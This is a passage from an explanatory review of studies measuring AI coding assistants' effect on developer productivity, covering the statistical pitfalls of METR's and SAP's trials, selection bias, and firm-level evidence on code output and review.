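The regression is better than the plot because it includes a baseline for each participant and each of the 12 tasks. If the hard task in the invented example is hard for everyone, a model with a separate baseline for each task correctly estimates that the saving is 20% and that the number of prompts has no effect.

But the same exercise can be easy for one person and hard for another. Suppose the two columns of the example describe a single debugging exercise, which takes 5 minutes by hand for people who spot the bug immediately and 20 for people who don't. Task baselines can't separate these cases. A model of log time with terms for AI and the number of prompts now gives badly wrong estimates, that AI saves 70% of the time and that each prompt adds 32%.

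The 70% saving is so large because it is for a task with AI but no prompts. Nobody used AI without prompting it, so the model extends the line through one and six prompts down to zero. The SAP estimate for chat has the same problem. With the number of prompts held fixed, the 36% saving compares a task without Copilot to a chat task with no prompts, which cannot exist. If each prompt is associated with 10% more time, a chat task with three prompts would have taken only about 14% less time than one without Copilot.

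The number of prompts is a post-assignment variable, meaning that researchers measure it after assigning the condition, which may have changed it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing people with the same value of such a variable generally has no causal interpretation unless the value would have been the same in both conditions. Without Copilot, the number of prompts is always zero, so any task with a prompt fails this requirement.

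Rated workload is also a post-assignment variable, and Copilot appeared to lower it. If the ratings depended only on how long people had worked, two tasks with the same rating would have taken the same time, and a model that held ratings fixed would show no time saving from Copilot, however large the actual saving was. Ratings reflect other things too, so the bias is probably smaller, but its direction is uncertain.

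Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) show how large the damage can be with an experiment in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of an American judge. A random half saw a version that mentioned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Mentioning this lowered support for keeping her in her current post by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

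After showing participants the biography, the researchers had asked how far they thought the judge's politics were from their own. When the researchers adjusted for the answers, the effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among participants who saw her as politically close, Trump's endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 points, and among the rest it seemed to lower support by 0.46. These estimates are misleading because the endorsement made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it.

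Even professional researchers who run experiments often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals.

### Comparing tasks as assigned

An as-assigned comparison groups tasks by whether the developer was allowed to use AI, regardless of whether she did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the result the intent-to-treat effect. It is the effect of offering access to AI, including to people who use it little or not at all. If developers prompt more on hard tasks, that can't bias the result, because the comparison doesn't use the number of prompts.

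The SAP study could have made such a comparison, assuming that the researchers divided the groups at random. The two tests they reported are less informative because group B had Copilot throughout. Suppose Copilot cut task time by about a third, which lowers log time by 0.4. Only half of the participants changed condition between the sessions, so average log time would differ by about 0.2 between the sessions and by about the same amount between the groups.

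With only about ten people in each group, the comparison between groups was unlikely to detect this. The comparison between sessions is more precise because it compares each person with themselves. If one person's log times have a standard deviation of 0.55 across tasks, the gap between sessions has a standard error of about 0.07. A gap of 0.2 would then usually be significant, and practice should have made it larger. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Copilot's average saving was less than a third, but it doesn't show that Copilot saved no time.

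A better analysis would compare group A's change between the sessions with group B's, as in the example with the 17% saving. With the same standard deviation, its standard error would be about 0.14, and it could reliably detect savings of about a third or more. It would be less precise than the published regression, but it would estimate the effect of having Copilot.

### From access to use

A manager deciding whether to buy a tool needs the as-assigned effect. A developer may instead want to know how AI affects the tasks on which she uses it. If people don't use the tool on some tasks, the as-assigned effect will usually be closer to zero than the effect of using it.

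*A Two-stage Inference Procedure for Sample Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) warns that comparing tasks with and without AI use would bring back the selection problem. Researchers can instead divide the effect of assignment by how much assignment changed actual use. This gives the complier average causal effect, where compliers are the cases in which someone uses AI if it is allowed and doesn't if it isn't.

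METR's 2025 trial provides the numbers for an example. In the labelled recordings, developers used AI on 83.6% of AI-allowed tasks and 5.6% of AI-disallowed ones, a difference of 78 percentage points. The as-assigned effect was 19% more time, or 0.174 in log time, so

complier effect = 0.174 / (0.836 − 0.056) = 0.223

which means 25% more time. If permission changed what developers did on 78 of every 100 tasks and made no difference on the other 22, the whole average effect must come from the 78. Scaling the published interval in the same way gives a range from about 3% to 53% more time, and it should be slightly wider, because the rates of use are also estimates.

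The calculation depends on several assumptions.

- Chance decided which tasks allowed AI, and the permission changed how often developers used it. Both hold in METR's trial.
- Permission affected task times only through the use that researchers counted. This is doubtful, because the 83.6% leaves out autocomplete, which developers had on most AI-allowed tasks. If autocomplete counts as use and they had it on all of them, the difference in use rises to 94 points and the effect falls to 20% more time.
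- Nobody used AI on a task only because it was forbidden there.
- Developers used AI equally often on tasks without a labelled recording. METR labelled the shorter recordings first, so this may be wrong.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses the same approach in a field experiment with customer service agents at Alibaba. Agents with access to an AI assistant didn't always use it, so the paper uses randomly assigned access as a proxy for their choice to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the two effects separately because they are answers to different questions.

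Scaling can't show whether chat works better than suggestions, or whether six prompts are too many. The groups differed only in whether they had Copilot, so the assignment can provide one overall effect of using it, but not separate effects for the kinds of use that developers chose for themselves.

### Randomising the kind of help

To compare kinds of help, researchers have to assign them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) assigned 243 programmers, most of them students, to work for up to 35 minutes without AI, with autocomplete only or with chat only. Participants couldn't switch from one kind of help to the other when a task was hard, so that choice could not explain a difference in speed between the groups.

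That experiment had no group with both kinds of help, so it can't test SAP's finding about combined use. A new trial could randomly assign each programming task to one of four conditions: no AI, suggestions, chat, or both. It should leave out summary and brainstorming tasks, or assign them only to chat or no AI. Developers given both might still use only one, so the trial would measure the effect of making both available, which is also what a company decides when it sets up the tool.

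Researchers could test the claim about heavy use by randomly assigning each task either a limit of three prompts or no limit. If tasks took less time on average with the limit, the later prompts were wasting time. If they took more, those prompts were helping, even though tasks with many prompts take longer than tasks with few. The comparison has to include every task in each condition, because developers would tend to reach the limit on harder tasks, and selecting only those would again confound the effect of prompting with task difficulty.

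### What the SAP study does show

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully control for confounds in a real workplace. Their tasks were simpler than developers' daily work, the developers programmed only in Java, and Copilot was the only assistant tested. They expect the findings to apply to similar assistants but call for more studies. They also warn that developers couldn't use suggestions for summaries and brainstorming, which affects their finding that only chat significantly increased the chance of completing a task. Everyone completed the brainstorming tasks, with or without Copilot.

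The study is more useful as a description of how professionals worked with an assistant that offered both suggestions and chat. Of the 20 participants with complete data, 14 used suggestions more often than chat. In the recordings, participants generated and discarded many suggestions by trial and error, but put more thought into chat prompts. We can learn little about coding agents from the study, because the chat's default mode only answered questions.

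A high number of prompts may also be a useful warning sign, even if prompting doesn't cause delays. In these sessions, tasks with more than six chat prompts mostly took longer than the average task without Copilot. A developer who reaches her seventh prompt on a similar exercise can reasonably suspect that the task is harder than it looked, but the data don't show whether sending another prompt would help.

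## Developers and tasks that drop out

An as-assigned comparison works only if developers are willing to work without AI on the tasks where the experiment disallows it, and by late 2025 many no longer were. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers were declining to join METR's second trial, or keeping some of their tasks out of it, because they didn't want to give up AI. This causes selection, the bias that arises when the developers or tasks in the data differ from those researchers want to study.

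### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025 and kept the main features of the first. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
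|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Weighting the two estimates from the second trial by their precision gives about 6% less time, with an interval from roughly 16% less to 5% more.

The returning developers' time ratio was 0.82, about 31% lower than the first trial's 1.19. Judging from the published intervals, chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large. AI had probably become more useful to these developers, unless the ten who came back were people it had slowed down less in the first trial.

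METR also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because the people and tasks that AI helps most may be missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is worded more confidently, describing the new data as suggesting "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method unreliable. Both intervals include zero effect, so METR's view rests partly on what participants told it and on its reasoning about who stayed away.

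### Developers who won't work without AI

One developer from the first trial wanted to help again but was torn about returning, saying "I really like using AI!" Others declined before any random assignment, so the comparison among those who joined is still fair. But if those who declined would have saved more time than those who joined, the later trial understates the average saving for developers in general.

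The pay cut probably made this worse. Suppose a maintainer values her time at $100 an hour and has 20 tasks she would do anyway, each taking an hour with AI. The trial disallows AI on ten of them and pays her $50 an hour.

| Her forecast for each task by hand | Extra hours of work | Value of those hours to her | Total pay at $50 | Total pay at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
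| 10 hours | 90 | $9,000 | $5,500 | $16,500 |

At $150 an hour, a developer gains by joining the study whatever benefit she expects from AI, but at $50 she gains only if she expects a modest one. Low pay therefore shrinks the sample and also tends to remove the people who expect the most from AI.

Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI. That may be right, but the pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

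### Tasks that developers never submit

Developers who join a study can still withhold tasks from it. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30.

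| Tasks she submits | Calculation | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | (70 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 100 | 25% |
| The 70, and half of the 30 | (70 × 10% + 15 × 60%) / 85 | 19% |
| Only the 70 | 10% | 10% |

Each figure is correct for the tasks she submitted, because random assignment still makes the comparison between them fair. The error comes from applying these figures to all her work.

METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound on the true effect for these developers. That depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, they badly overestimated the average saving, so a developer who withholds a task because they expect AI to do it in a tenth of the time may be expecting too large a saving. But AI performed best on the tasks where developers in that trial expected the largest savings. If that still holds, the missing tasks probably do have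 above-average savings, though smaller than developers think.

### Tasks left undone when AI is disallowed

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI. One finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Because tasks dropped out after random assignment, and whether they did depended on the assignment, the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable.

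Suppose the 30 tasks that suit AI are also longer, taking 120 minutes without AI and 48 with it, while the other 70 take 60 minutes without AI and 54 with it. If developers finish every task, the average is 78 minutes without AI and 52.2 with it, a saving of 33%. If they instead skip the 30 long tasks when AI is disallowed, the average without AI falls to 60 minutes, the average with AI stays at 52.2, and the apparent saving shrinks to 13%.

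Adjusting for forecasts helps correct for dropped tasks, but not if developers abandon the tasks that turn out harder than forecast. The remaining AI-disallowed tasks are then the ones that went well, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

The bias can also go the other way if developers skip short, tedious jobs when they can't use AI, because the average AI-disallowed task then gets longer and AI looks better. The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks could also push the estimate in either direction. That developer's times count only towards the AI-allowed average, so they make AI look better if the developer is fast and worse if the developer is slow. Giving each developer a separate baseline prevents this, because that developer then has no influence on the estimated effect. METR judged unfinished tasks a less severe problem than missing developers and withheld tasks.

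### Putting bounds on what is missing

Researchers can't observe the saving on tasks that never entered the trial, but they can calculate how much those tasks could change the answer:

overall saving = (1 − m) × observed saving + m × saving on the missing work

Here m is the missing share of all the work, measured in the hours it would take without AI. In the example where the developer withholds 15 of her 100 tasks, m is 0.15. The formula gives 0.85 × 18.8% + 0.15 × 60%, which is the correct 25%.

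The next table applies the formula to METR's second trial, taking the pooled 6% as the observed saving in hours.

| Share of hours missing | AI saves nothing on them | AI saves 30% | AI saves 60% | AI saves 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% | 33% | 53% |

The last column gives an upper limit, because it assumes AI saves all the time on the missing work. If a fifth of the hours are missing, the overall saving can't exceed 25%. For AI to have halved the total time, at least 47% of the hours would have to be missing, or 40% if the saving on the measured work was 16%, the favourable end of the interval. So selection could easily make a moderate saving look small, but it could hide a very large one only if much of the work is missing.

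There is no equally hard limit on how much AI can slow developers down, since it can make a task take any amount longer. A lower bound on the speedup needs an assumption, such as that AI doesn't slow developers down on the tasks they withheld. That's plausible for tasks they withheld because AI seemed useful, but the first trial shows that such impressions can be wrong.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the value of m. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks, but that isn't the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withhold a fifth of their tasks, only 8% of tasks are missing. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But the share of tasks missing can understate the share of hours missing. If a developer submits ten one-hour tasks and withholds one that would take 20 hours by hand,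 she has withheld 9% of her tasks and two thirds of her hours. A future trial could get a rough estimate of m with almost no extra work by asking developers to record each task they withhold and forecast how long it would take.

Unfinished tasks need a different calculation. Suppose a trial assigns ten tasks to each condition. With AI, developers finish all ten, in 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 60 and 90 minutes. Without AI, they finish only eight, in an average of 45 minutes. If developers would also finish with AI any task they can finish without it, two of the ten tasks finished with AI would have gone unfinished without it. Researchers don't know which two, so they calculate the average time with AI twice, leaving out first the two fastest tasks and then the two slowest.

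| AI-allowed tasks they leave out | Average with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 min | 17% |
| The two longest | 28.1 min | 37.5% |
| The two shortest | 43.8 min | 3% |

The time saving on tasks that developers would finish with or without the assistant is between 3% and 37.5%, before allowing for chance. Just two missing tasks make the range this wide, so it's worth paying developers to finish the tasks they start.

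### How much the effect varied

Losing some tasks would hardly affect the estimate if AI helped about equally with every task. TFD's March 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data examines whether the effect varied among the tasks and developers that took part. TFD estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

That gap is in the direction we would expect if METR's argument is right, but it is weak evidence. The reanalysis gives no confidence intervals. Judging from METR's intervals, the gap of about 0.08 in log time has a standard error of at least 0.11. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, because it gave a larger difference. A threshold in minutes also mostly picks out long tasks. A ten-hour task that AI should cut to nine hours meets it, but a 50-minute task that AI should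 cut to five minutes does not.

To compare developers, TFD fitted a mixed-effects model with a random slope for AI. The model gives an average saving of 7% and a largest individual saving of 25%. The 25% figure is more believable than the best raw result would be, because the model has shrunk it towards the average, but it is still the highest of 57 estimates.

TFD then makes a rough guess at the effect of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and resemble the most favourable part of the data. Averaging the task results with the missing half included gives about 9.5%, and doing the same for the best developer gives about 28.5%. Their mean is about 19%, but TFD reports 20%, presumably because it uses unrounded figures. In the formula for the overall saving, this means assuming that AI saves 34% on a missing half.

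TFD warns that this can't correct for selection and isn't a best guess. It isn't an upper bound either, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. If the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks was right about them, AI would have cut the time for each by 90%.

### Higher pay, shorter trials and assigning whole developers

METR's most direct proposal is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for months may give it up for a week. But raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the wages for 800 two-hour tasks from $80,000 to $240,000, and it still wouldn't recruit anyone who refuses to work without AI at any price. A week is also too short for large projects, which may be where agents help most.

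Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole trial removes the reason to withhold particular tasks, though developers in the AI-disallowed group may still postpone tasks they would hate to do by hand. It also discourages more people from joining. Developers who quit after learning their group cause a worse problem than those who never join, because only those in the AI-disallowed group quit. This design also makes the estimate much less precise. If two tasks by the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, 800 tasks from 57 developers provide about as much information as 163 independent tasks.

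### Fixed tasks

METR is also considering a return to set exercises, in which researchers choose the tasks. Developers couldn't withhold tasks, but the researchers' selection would replace the developers', and people could still decline to join or give up halfway.

Measuring work without AI is also becoming expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating the time without AI and measuring only the time with it. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would take a programmer 80 hours without AI. The post estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour with AI would cost about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Using two or three engineers per task would double or triple the cost. At the implied rate of about $200 an hour, having people do 50 such 80-hour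 tasks once each without AI would cost $800,000.

If the interpreter really takes 40 hours by hand instead of the estimated 80, the calculated speedup from AI is twice what it should be. This error cancels out when researchers compare models on the same tasks, because every result uses the same 80-hour estimate. The tests could therefore show progress between models fairly well even if they gave the wrong answer about how much AI speeds up the work.

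### Estimating the time without AI from transcripts

In METR's transcript study, by Amy Deng, a language model estimated how long the successful part of seven staff members' work would have taken without AI, which gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, so developers can't refuse to take part for that reason.

The transcript method has the opposite selection problem to METR's trial. People use a coding agent where they expect it to help, so the transcripts contain many of the kinds of tasks that developers withheld from the trial and few of those they prefer to do by hand. The two methods therefore err in opposite directions, but the true speedup doesn't necessarily lie between their results, because those results come from different people and tasks.

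Deng checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones. Staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one person made another eight estimates from only the resulting pull requests and issues. The correlation in log time was 0.83, so the model was good at telling long tasks from short ones. But its estimates were higher than the human ones in most of the 34 cases, and a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias. A model that doubled every estimate would have the same correlation and would also double the factor.

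METR gives several reasons why the model may overestimate speedup. The model tends to count a task as successful if the user stopped without complaining. It evaluates each session separately, so it can count the same work twice if a later session redoes it. It also estimates the time a generic experienced engineer would need, but staff usually do work they specialise in and would finish sooner. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, every estimate was below the model's. Even those estimates may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit of AI.

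The transcripts also include work that people did only because AI made it quick. For one staff member, this was 3.5 of eight pull requests and about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Suppose that person's measured factor was 6. If the extra work was worth nothing, they produced only 3.2 times as much useful work as they would have in the same hours without AI. If it was worth as much as the rest, the factor is still 6. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) therefore expects the gain in value to be no larger than the gain on the tasks people do once they have AI.

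Even a correct speedup factor applies only to the hours spent with the agent. METR's example is a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the speed and spends four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup factor is 2.5. METR suggests testing the method against a randomised trial, but that would require people to work without AI again, at least for a while.

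### Comparing two AI models

Researchers can avoid the AI-disallowed condition by randomly assigning people to a newer or an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. Participants worked with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run as fast as possible.

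People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast, a time ratio of 0.55. METR published this as an unpolished note on a pilot. The pilot used only one task, so it can't show how the advantage varies between tasks. That task, optimising a script, also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can run it and check at once whether a change helped.

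The speedup factor also depends on which result researchers use to compare times. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 45% after 4 hours and by 50% after 8, while people with the newer one reach the same marks after 3 and 4.4 hours. People with the newer model then reach the 45% mark 1.3 times as fast, but the 50% mark 1.8 times as fast. When progress slows towards the end, a small difference in quality can look like a large difference in speed.

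The pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI. That would require multiplying two ratios:

time with Fable 5 / time without AI = 0.55 × (time with Opus 4.6 / time without AI)

Compared with working without AI, Fable 5 cuts the time for this task by about 72% if Opus 4.6 halves it, and by 45% if Opus 4.6 saves nothing. The pilot is compatible with both. The ratio of time with Opus 4.6 to time without AI may not exist, because people without AI might never reach the same result. A company choosing between two models doesn't need that ratio, but measuring the total effect of AI requires it.

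Withdrawing a model from everyone also prevents developers from opting out of the comparison. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 GitHub developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase.

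That result doesn't contradict METR's pilot. About 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already merged within a week before the model came out, so that share had little room to rise. Hua also found no clear change in the time from opening a pull request to merging it, but developers usually open one after writing most of the code. A model that halved the time spent writing code could leave both measures unchanged.

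## What a shorter task time says about output

If a developer spends 30% of her week coding and AI cuts her coding time by 20%, it frees 6% of her week. In a 40-hour week, that is 2.4 of her 12 coding hours. The effect on her output depends on how she uses the time she saves.

| What she does with the 2.4 hours | Change in output |
|---|---|
| The same mix of coding, meetings and other work as before | 6% more of everything, since 1/0.94 ≈ 1.06 |
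| Only more coding | 25% more code and no more of anything else |
| Goes home early | None |

The share of her week spent coding also limits the gain. Even if AI reduced coding time to zero, she would still need 28 hours for her other work, so her output could rise by at most 43% unless AI sped up that work too.

### Where the saved hours go

Review and rework can use up part of the saving. Suppose the 12 hours of coding produce six pull requests, so AI saves 24 minutes on each. If a colleague needs 10 more minutes to review each one, and the developer needs 5 more to fix what the colleague finds, the team saves only 9 minutes per pull request, or 54 minutes a week instead of 2.4 hours.

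Limited review capacity can cancel the gain entirely. Suppose a team writes 40 pull requests a week and its reviewers can check 40. With AI the team writes 50, but the reviewers still check 40, so the team finishes no more than before. After four weeks, 40 pull requests are waiting and each new one has to wait a week.

AI can also lead developers to take on work they would otherwise skip. One engineer surveyed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, and described such jobs as "larger changes that I never would have taken on in the past". A trial with a fixed list of tasks misses this work, so if the work is valuable, the time ratio understates the benefit of AI. But suppose the developer in the example uses AI to write six small scripts, spending half an hour on each. Those three hours are more than AI saved her, so she finishes her main work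 later than she would have without AI, and if nobody needs the scripts, there is no benefit to offset the delay.

### Counting output instead of minutes

Researchers can capture some of these effects by counting what developers produce over weeks or months, but the counts can rise without anyone achieving more. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, everyone added the same feature to the same application. Developers with AI added an average of 643 lines of code, compared with 216 for those without it. The medians were 123 and 166, so the typical AI user wrote less, and a few very long solutions pulled up the average. The longest had 10,788 lines but no extra features, and about 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library.

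Pull requests are a better unit because colleagues review them, but splitting them still inflates the count. Releases and resolved customer requests are closer to what an employer wants, but they are rarer and depend on many people besides the developer using AI.

### Three randomised company trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials that randomised access to Copilot. The trials ran in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as people typed.

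| Company | Developers analysed | What chance decided | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Who got access for the first eight months | 27% more | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | Who got access for the first five months | 18% more | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | Which teams got access up to six weeks earlier | 54% more | 43 points |
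| Combined | 4,867 | | 26% more | 10 points |

The interval around the combined estimate runs from about 6% to 46% more pull requests. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, so the gain there was about one extra pull request a month per developer.

The 26% figure applies to developers who used Copilot because the company offered it. Many who were offered it didn't use it. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Across all developers offered Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture, whether or not they used it, the estimated effect of the offer was 4.7% more pull requests, with an interval from about 2% fewer to 12% more. Cui and colleagues argue that the 26% figure may be a better guide for managers now that far more developers use such tools.

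The combined estimate leaves out a second Accenture trial, which was abandoned after layoffs hit 42% of participants. The estimated effect in that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, but Copilot lowered the share of successful builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) at Accenture by about 17%.

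Cui and colleagues also analysed the same companies without relying on random assignment, by comparing how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot. This gave an increase of 8% at Microsoft, where the randomised estimate was 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where it was 18%. Chance may explain part of these differences, and the two methods describe somewhat different groups of users. But the differences go in opposite directions, so readers can't assume that non-randomised estimates always err the same way.

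A moderate effect on output, such as the 26%, is compatible with a very large effect on an exercise. In the toy web server exercise, Copilot cut the time by 56%, equivalent to 126% more tasks per hour. If coding fills 30% of the week, a 56% cut in coding time frees 17% of the week, enough for about 20% more output. The 30% is only an assumption, and a toy server isn't typical work.

### More code, longer reviews

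The large studies of coding agents described here compare adopters with non-adopters, without random assignment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period in firms that hadn't adopted yet.

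After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of resolved issues (tasks that a firm closes in its tracking system once the code is in use) didn't clearly increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton considered whether firms were resolving larger issues rather than more of them, but found no sign of this when they used a model to predict how long each issue would take.

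Output therefore grew much less than code, but it may still have grown. The 6% gain in the opening example would be within the 12% limit.

A firm might buy agents just as it starts a new product or reorganises its teams, which would confound the comparison. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of the purchase depends largely on legal approval, security checks and pilots, which take longer in some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible but remains an assumption.

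### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, an agent that works alongside the developer, and an agent that works alone.

| Public activity | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
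| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a tool because they are starting a busy project, and would have written more code anyway. To reduce this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. They also tested the method on two programming tools without AI and found very small effects, so busy spells probably don't explain most of the increase. But the data cover only public projects, so developers who move their work from private to public projects would seem to produce more.

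The 180% increase in commits is an average of individual developers' percentage changes, not the increase in their combined commits. It gives the same weight to someone who rarely commits as to someone who commits constantly. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. The effects were larger for less active developers, as in this example.

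The estimate for releases also covers fewer developers, because the method requires at least one release in the weeks before adoption and most developers had none. Part of the drop from 180% to 30% may therefore reflect differences between the two groups of developers.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to human work that AI doesn't replace. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the further effort stays the same, output rises by a factor of

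[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort. It is zero if code can't replace effort at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount raises it by hardly more than that.

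The estimate of σ comes from the same drop the model is supposed to explain, so it doesn't independently confirm the explanation. The formula also assumes people don't spend the hours they save on review, though a well-run team presumably would. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves.

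Released software can also go unused. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. They found that more new apps have been released since mid-2025, but found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Agents at Microsoft and in open source

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who used command-line agents in the week of January 5, 2026. They used 15 months of earlier data and engineers who never used the agents to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. By late April, the adopters had merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Engineers at Microsoft already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is a gain over working with older AI tools rather than without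 AI.

When the researchers applied the method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they got a change of −1%, so the method doesn't routinely show false gains. But the test can't rule out that the engineers who tried agents first were also starting busier projects in January. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

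They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on at least five days. The researchers mention that lighter tasks could produce this pattern, but days off could too. Suppose an engineer uses an agent every working day, merges one pull request a day, and gains nothing from the agent. A full week then has five days of use and five pull requests, while a week with two days off has three of each, so the agent would seem to raise output by 67%.

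*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that the gain in commits after projects adopted coding agents depended on which AI tools they already had. In 401 open-source projects with no visible earlier AI tool, commits rose by 36% after an agent's first pull request. In 117 projects that already used AI in their editors, commits rose by 3%, with an interval from about 14% fewer to 23% more. The difference between the two estimates is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the projects that already used AI were also more popular and busier, which may have made it harder for agents to add to their output.

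Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents. This leaves out projects that tried an agent and soon gave up, so the estimates may be too high for a typical adopter.

### Does maintenance use up the saving?

Developers may later lose the time they save if AI code is harder to change. Agarwal and colleagues found that after projects adopted agents, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 35% to 43%. However, in the projects that already used AI editors, that measure began to rise two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't be the whole cause of the increase.

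The randomised second phase of the experiment by Borg and colleagues is a more direct test. Working without AI, new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the rest (p = 0.56). The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for the AI-assisted code.

So there is no sign that maintenance used up the time saved, but the experiment can't rule out an extra half hour per change. The trial's Bayesian analysis is just as uncertain. It gives a 76% probability that code from habitual AI users was quicker to extend, but under 40% if it starts from a pessimistic view of AI. The trial also covered only one change to a small application, with tools from late 2024, so it can't show what happens after years of changes or when agents have written most of the code.

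### Why the results are hard to pool

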